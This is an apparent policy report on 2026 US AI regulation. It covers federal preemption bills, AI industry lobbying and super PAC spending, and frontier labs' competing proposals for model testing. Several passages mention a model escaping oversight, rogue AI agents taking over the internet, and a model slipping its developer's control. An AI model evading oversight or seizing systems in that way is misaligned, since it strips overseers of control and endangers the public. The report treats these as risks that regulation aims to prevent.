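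This is a large change from August 2024, when OpenAI objected to California regulating catastrophic risks at all. The company now treats state laws as models for a federal one. This gives OpenAI nearly uniform rules even if Congress never acts, and any federal law will probably start from a text the company has already adapted to.

Lehane accepts that legislators may have to add provisions to win votes, but warns that too many would lead to "policy creep." Under the plan, states would be free to experiment with youth protection, electricity and AI education, but would mostly copy frontier safety provisions rather than write their own.

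Reverse federalism weakens the argument that companies need Congress to protect them from conflicting state rules, because each state that copies the shared text makes those rules more uniform. The remaining concern is about laws that states haven't passed yet.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A discussion draft is released for comment and has not been formally introduced.

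The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the same threshold as California's. Each would have to report serious incidents and publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. Penalties would be up to $1 million per day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A month-long violation could cost about $30 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

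The draft would change CAISI the most, moving it out of NIST and authorizing $100 million a year for it, about ten times its reported allocation. CAISI now tests models by agreement, and the draft would turn it into something close to a regulator. CAISI would license the organizations that audit developers, set minimum requirements for audits, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of auditors that broke the rules. The Commerce Department could also set the "minimum quality" of the frameworks that companies publish, which would address Bullock's complaint about xAI. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so CAISI would not be independent of the administration.

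In exchange, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a company does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws would still apply. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

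### Would the preemption cost more than the bill gains?

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety introduced so far, but he concludes that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

He would accept the clause if it covered only the three frontier laws, since the country would be trading state audits and disclosure for stronger federal versions. He doubts that a court would read it so narrowly. When Congress reserves a subject for federal law, courts often consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on the sale of certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, whose operations federal law covered. Otherwise a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by describing it as a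 rule about selling meat.

A state law that forbids companies to offer a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children regulates a product on sale. But if a developer can comply only by retraining its model, the law in practice regulates training, and a court could strike it down. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, along with Colorado's new law on automated decisions. He is less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the states' remaining power over deployment would be illusory, because developers can build a violation into a model before anyone deploys it.

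Bullock is more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects AI's risks to grow quickly during those years and states to do things that were politically unrealistic in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a weak federal compromise might last well beyond the three years.

OpenAI supports much of the draft. Lehane calls it "a productive step forward" and says no draft that could realistically pass will be perfect. He doesn't address Bullock's reading of the clause, but he indirectly responds to the point about future laws by warning about policy creep. Bullock wants states to be able to add duties as models become more dangerous, while Lehane thinks piecemeal additions would undo a national standard.

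The industry could reasonably answer that CAISI could update its rules without waiting for Congress, but whether it would do so depends on who runs the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that Secretary Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and the draft would leave states with no way to act if the department chose to do little. Bullock also finds it unclear whether CAISI could make a developer fix problems an auditor found. On the evidence so far, his argument is stronger, although he also thinks that doing nothing is no longer defensible.

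### From a ceiling to a floor

The sponsors seem to have responded to some of the criticism. On July 23 they introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. The bill expressly leaves states free to protect minors, regulate people and businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases.

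This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock said he could accept. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The clause would stop states from enforcing such requirements as well as adopting them, so it would affect laws already on the books despite the word "new". The bill goes further than the draft in one respect, because its preemption section has no end date.

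The bill would also change which developers have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit, applying these requirements to those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A heavily funded start-up with few customers could therefore fall under the federal law while staying below California's revenue threshold. Obernolte's office still presents the change as help for small companies, and it would help most of them, since very few spend $1 billion on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes the revision overall but criticizes the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

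On November 19, Trahan went further and released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption."

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Duration | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development | Three years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |
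| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports; emergency orders against dangerous models |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet released | Full text not yet released |

If federal law set only a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline when the federal one was longer. Companies would take on new federal duties and still have to watch every state legislature, which is nearly the opposite of the preemption campaign's goal. A court or an agency would also have to decide what "more protective" means. If a state required a brief report within a day and federal law required a thorough one within a week, it isn't obvious which would protect people better.

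### Where Congress and the courts stand

Congress has passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two House committees. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold both chambers, which improves the prospects for a federal floor. Trump would still have to sign such a bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, and his administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved, and the election has strengthened that argument.

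The courts have not settled much either. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before any court ruled on the challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements." The challengers got much of what they wanted, but no court precedent they could use against California or New York.

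The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made another argument on July 1, when it asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Implied preemption means that a court can set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law even if Congress never said it was overriding state law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The argument is also harder to apply to the frontier laws, because Congress has not yet created a regulatory scheme for catastrophic risks that they could conflict with.

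According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still unclear at the end of November whether the Justice Department's task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a law.

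## How much do AI companies spend on politics, and does it change the outcome?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is roughly four times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The super PACs mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway, and they did badly in the few close races they entered. The money's effect on legislation is less clear. Much of the industry wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in the clearest vote so far.

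### What companies and groups have to disclose

An organization that lobbies the federal government has to report who lobbied for it, on which subjects and at what cost. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* collects these reports. The reports don't show what a lobbyist asked for, so a company's report would look much the same whether the company was trying to pass a bill or block it. They also leave out state lobbying, including companies' efforts against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

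A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit, doesn't have to name its donors, or even say how much it has raised and spent until it files an annual tax return, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. Elections can't be most of its work. It must report any ads it buys in a federal campaign and any gift to a federal PAC, but it usually doesn't have to report issue ads, such as those that attack state regulation without supporting a candidate.

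Sponsored travel costs far less, and it gives companies time with the people who write bills. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade group, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026. The group included lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and senior aides to two leaders of the Democrats' AI task force. They spent three days with executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. House staff must disclose who paid for such a trip and what it cost.

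The trip is good evidence that the trade group had access to the aides, but weak evidence that it influenced the Great American AI Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the bill four days after the aides returned, and the trade group praised it. However, the 269-page draft is too long to have been written in those four days, and it would make audits mandatory, whereas the trade group's members were lobbying for voluntary standards, according to Shaw.

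### Lobbying totals

Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their lobbying quickly, but the older technology companies still spend more. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives these federal totals:

| Company | First half of 2026 | Compared with earlier spending |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Little changed |
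| Microsoft | About $5 million | Little changed |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a watchdog group. POGO estimates that the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

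These tallies don't quite match. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, which would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic outspent Nvidia that quarter with only about $2 million. Amended filings or different ways of counting fees to outside lobbying firms could explain the gap.

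None of these sums is large by Washington standards. LegiList counts $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company together spent $50.9 million that year, about 1 percent of the total, according to figures in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Much of that money probably had little to do with frontier models, since these companies also lobby on issues such as chip exports, privacy and antitrust.

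### Who pays for the super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025. It wants one national rulebook for AI and opposes politicians who push stricter state laws. Four people gave $50 million of the $50.3 million that the super PAC reported for 2025. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, according to NOTUS.

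Brockman's gift to Leading the Future was personal, and NOTUS does not list OpenAI among the group's main donors, though journalists often treat the group as representing OpenAI. OpenAI has its own lobbyists and positions. According to Stan, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, a legislator who sees $25 million from the household of OpenAI's president may not care much that it didn't come from the company.

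In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its main super PAC had reported about $75 million in receipts through the end of March. Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may belong to Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot that doesn't have to name its donors. Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on ads promoting federal regulation over state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

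Meta, unlike OpenAI, is spending company money. Michigan Public reported that Meta funds super PACs aimed at shaping AI policy in Texas and California, and that it and Google both fund another focused on California's legislature. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* put Meta's planned spending at roughly $65 million, mostly on state races. The $79 million total covers only congressional races, so it excludes most of Meta's spending.

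Innovation Council Action also announced a large sum but, at first, seems to have spent little of it. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched the nonprofit in March 2026 with a plan to spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer searched federal and state records and found no spending by the group. A YouTube video the group had posted about American AI companies had 15 views. A spokesperson said reports of its budget were accurate. The group may have been saving its money for the November elections, or spending it on things it doesn't have to report until it files a tax return.

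Public First Action, a nonprofit with several affiliated super PACs, is on the other side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. It generally supports state AI laws and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network, where that condition doesn't apply.

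Anthropic's condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Outsiders can't check how much this happens, because the group doesn't disclose its donors. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

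The two networks' policies are more similar than their ads suggest. Both want some guardrails, especially for children, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Carson told CNBC that he would accept preemption as part of a "comprehensive federal approach." Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said the group supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act.

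### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future nevertheless spent about $8 million trying to keep Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, out of Congress, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version than the one that became law. In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was likely to take the seat.

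An early ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." By March 2026 the network had spent $1.95 million against Bores, but a poll for Public First Action put him in first place with 20 percent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Public First Action supports Bores, so a one-point lead in its poll is weak evidence that he was ahead. But he was clearly still competitive despite the attacks, which may have helped him by making him better known in a crowded field.

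His supporters then outspent his opponents by more than two to one. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which draws on FEC data, reports that groups favoring AI safety spent $19.26 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him. Other accounts put the support as low as $11 million, perhaps because they count different groups or stop at different dates. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that the Public First network alone spent roughly $13 million. A separate super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million.

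On June 23 Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent. Lasher was a state assemblyman who had worked for Nadler and had his support. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help Lasher, who was already the favorite. The four-point gap is small enough that the attack ads could have made the difference, but Bores might also have lost by much more without $19 million of support. There is no way to tell what the result would have been without the spending.

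Even if the ads did beat Bores, Leading the Future gained very little from them. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Other politicians may have taken the primary as a warning that sponsoring a strict AI law might bring millions of dollars of attack ads, though they could also see that it might bring twice as much in support.

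### The November midterms

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come, according to CNBC. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one, Bores's.

A super PAC can produce numbers like these by giving modest sums to candidates who are already far ahead. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modeled themselves, won all 74 of the 2026 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

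The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. They put $50.7 million into primaries, according to Sledge, but as of late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how far the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future still had about $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million. It would presumably have spent more of that money if it had believed its help would win close races.

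AI groups did poorly in competitive races, especially Leading the Future. The table lists the competitive races in which an AI group spent more than $200,000 and the result was known on November 4, using figures from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
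| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
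| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); Larsen's super PAC: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Stan puts the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million. White calculates that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races, spending $74.7 million on the losing side. We can learn little about AI groups from that total, because $64 million of it was crypto money spent on a single Ohio Senate race.

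Party probably explains these results better than anyone's view of AI regulation does, so they don't show that AI money made these candidates lose. Democrats won control of Congress, and nearly all the losers in the table were Republicans. Public First won in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and lost in Alabama, where it supported one.

Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits local anger over them with helping some Democrats. But a voter who doesn't want a data center nearby might have no opinion about safety audits. In June, Rogelberg cited a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues.

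Leading the Future's ads don't always mention AI. Before the Texas primary in March, its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad calling the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior," according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ad mentioned investment in technology but not AI. Gober won the nomination, so Leading the Future got a friendly candidate, but his win doesn't show that Texans agreed with the group's policies.

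### Does the money change laws?

Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians." White made a similar point before the New York primary, saying the winning side would use its victories as a threat. If they are right, counting wins misses most of the effect, because the money might deter legislators from introducing bills. That effect is very hard to test, since bills that are never written leave no record.

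Politicians' public actions don't suggest much fear of this spending. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits, less than two weeks after Bores lost. In Utah, Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state senate and won his race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). These cases are limited evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law and a Utah state senate seat matters much less than a seat in Congress.

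The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is a better counterexample to the idea that rich companies get what they pay for, although it is evidence only about lobbying and not about super PACs, since it came in July 2025, a month before Leading the Future existed. Even so, a lobbyist who can't get a moratorium passed may still be able to change a deadline or a fine in a bill that few people are watching. The RAISE Act's reduced fines may be an example, but Governor Hochul also had California's milder law to copy.

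Comparing spending with results can overstate the effect of super PAC money and understate the effect of lobbying. Super PACs prefer likely winners, so the candidates they support tend to win even when the money has no effect. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that AI companies are spending so much on lobbying because "the American people are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation." If he is right, lobbying will increase as new laws pass, so it will look ineffective even if it weakens every one of them.

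CNBC's account of the crypto industry has a related weakness. It attributes a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, to Fairshake's heavy spending in the 2024 elections. But Trump, who had courted the crypto industry, also won the presidency in those elections, so Congress might have passed the law without Fairshake's spending.

There is little systematic research on how AI companies influence policy. The best-known study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), predates the AI super PACs. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its management of information.

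These numbers show how many experts mentioned each method, but they don't measure how well any of them works. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field. Still, the emphasis on agenda-setting fits the history of the state laws, because all three require the kind of published safety plan that Anthropic proposed in 2024. If Anthropic's letter did influence legislators, it had far more effect than the $27 million that AI groups spent on one Manhattan primary.

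## Which federal rules do the companies reject, and which do they ask for?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want federal rules for frontier models, but they disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to stop a release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a mandatory federal test with an advisory result, while Anthropic would let the government block a dangerous model. Nvidia, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz worry more about rules that would leave a few organizations in control of powerful models. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the laboratories want rules that only they can afford.

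### How the companies' positions changed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous."

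Cruz's question encouraged that answer, and someone could want licenses for a few very powerful models and still dislike the system Cruz described. But Altman didn't ask again for a licensing agency, and two months earlier OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws.

Anthropic moved in the other direction, toward stricter rules. In 2024 it tried to narrow California's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. By June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* was calling for "more serious and binding regulation," modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which tests aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. He explains the change by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He says the cyber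 capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model proved that the risks were real.

That is a coherent reason to change position. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason, because a large company with a leading model can afford testing more easily than Anthropic could in 2024.

In 2024, Google told California to regulate people who misuse AI rather than its developers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a regulator for frontier developers.

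### Three plans for testing

The leading laboratories published their plans within six weeks of one another. OpenAI released *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, and Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's essay on June 10. On July 14, Google DeepMind head Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

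| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus private assessors that CAISI certifies | The developer and an independent evaluator; later perhaps a government agency | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer, unless an agency or a court intervenes | The developer at first; later the model must pass the body's tests |
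| What is mandatory | CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI is ready; yearly audits; incident reports | Testing for four kinds of risk; outside evaluation; risk reports every six months; incident reports | Nothing at first; later, passing the tests |
| If government lacks capacity | The developer may release after a deadline | Private evaluators do the work | Industry money pays for staff and computing power |
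| State law | Congress overrides state laws on the same risks | Congress overrides state law only if the federal rules match Anthropic's strongest proposals | Not addressed |

OpenAI would have the developer publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them, and then decide for itself how to proceed. The company argues that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also defended the design. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ball's view that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency keeps the process from becoming a licensing regime. thezvi doubts that the results would stay advisory in an emergency, because if a test showed enough danger, the government would probably step in and the major laboratories would cooperate, whether or not a statute required them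 to.

The weakest part of OpenAI's plan is the deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI can't finish one in time because it lacks staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. CAISI reportedly has $10 million a year, so it could easily become overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would still address the legitimate worry behind the deadline, that a developer could wait forever.

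Khan also worries that developers could lose their state duties before working federal ones replace them. Congress could override state laws on the day it passed a statute, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how fast AI is improving itself.

Anthropic's plan is less like the FAA than Amodei's essay suggests. In the essay, frontier models have to pass technical tests, and the government can block or reverse a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a comparison of the three executives' plans, describes this as a power to block releases "immediately, from Day 1." But in Anthropic's framework, the outside evaluator mainly reviews a risk report that the developer publishes every six months. Those provisions don't clearly require each new model to wait for the evaluator's verdict. The framework lists the blocking power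 under "possible approaches," and Anthropic says lawmakers could begin with something lighter.

Anthropic also offers ways to limit the agency's power. Under one, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act just because its own staff thought a model was dangerous. This protects companies from a politically hostile agency, but it gives the evaluator most of the power, and developers would have a strong reason to hire a lenient one. To address this, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones in high-stakes cases.

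OpenAI's plan would let a developer release a model if CAISI's evaluation is overdue. But under Anthropic's plan, failing to complete an outside evaluation would be a violation, and the agency could seek to stop the developer from releasing further models.

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US stockbrokers fund and must obey, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. The AI version would test models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

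Hassabis wanted the AI watchdog he proposed to be operating "before year-end," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

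Google's June paper has the same basic structure but would require less of developers. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own safety framework. Outside auditors would check its procedures once a year, let it respond to their findings before they finished their report, and send the report confidentially to the regulator. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would instead publish their reviews and could openly disagree with the developer. Google says audits of the models themselves could come once good standards exist.

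According to Axios, Altman proposed in a Financial Times article a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and would use access to models and markets to make them comply. An uncertified company could presumably lose that access, so Altman seems to accept at the international level a kind of gatekeeping that OpenAI's blueprint rules out for CAISI.

### The case for open weights and for regulating uses

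On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. He persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter, "Open Weights and American AI ..." according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just performed as well as frontier models, which made it easier to argue that America needed strong open models of its own.

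Nvidia has a commercial interest here too. It sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while a company that sells access to a closed model may lose a customer when someone downloads a good open model for free.

Four days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future. Amodei had replied to supporters of open weights on July 27 by calling for mandatory safety testing. He also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. But he did not support a blanket ban on open models.

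OpenAI signed the letter seven weeks after asking Congress to make federal evaluation compulsory, and Google signed after proposing a regulator, so signing did not imply opposition to testing. Axios wrote that Altman was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide." The same week, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development, and Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it.

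Supporting open models in general doesn't settle which rules should apply to a dangerous one. Khan notes that OpenAI's incident reports would miss open models, because a developer can't see what happens to copies others have downloaded. Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models before release, while a dangerous model can still be held back.

Andreessen Horowitz rejects any testing of developers. Its chief legal officer told California in 2024 that government should punish harmful uses of AI as it punishes other crimes. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict what a model will do. Another is that the law applies equally to users of small and large models. Google agrees for most everyday uses. It argues in its June paper that conduct that is illegal without AI is illegal with it, and that rules should address a system's outputs.

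Andreessen Horowitz can reasonably doubt that the harms frontier rules address will happen, but punishing misuse would do little to prevent them. The threat of prison may not deter a foreign hacker beyond the reach of American courts, and punishment can't undo a pandemic. If a model escaped its developer's control, there might be no human user to charge.

### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, the debate shifted from testing models to how fast companies should build them. Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace frontier development and warning that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) replied that "Dario is right." Altman and Hassabis also agreed that day, although Hassabis said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

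Amodei acknowledged that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Sacks made the same point about China and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture."

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

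US antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. It gives much less protection to rivals that privately agree to produce less. Three rival executives endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, which doesn't prove such an agreement. But the subscribers would have a stronger case if the executives coordinated a voluntary slowdown than if they lobbied Congress for a compulsory one. Thomas (2026) argues in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that any law creating an industry regulator should include an antitrust exception for coordination on safety.

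The federal government did not respond with legislation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On September 29, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police." *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in late October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a political liability.

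The laboratory leaders tried again on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column published two days later, collected their statements:

- **Amodei** proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases.
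- **Altman and Greg Brockman**, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold.
- **Hassabis** endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

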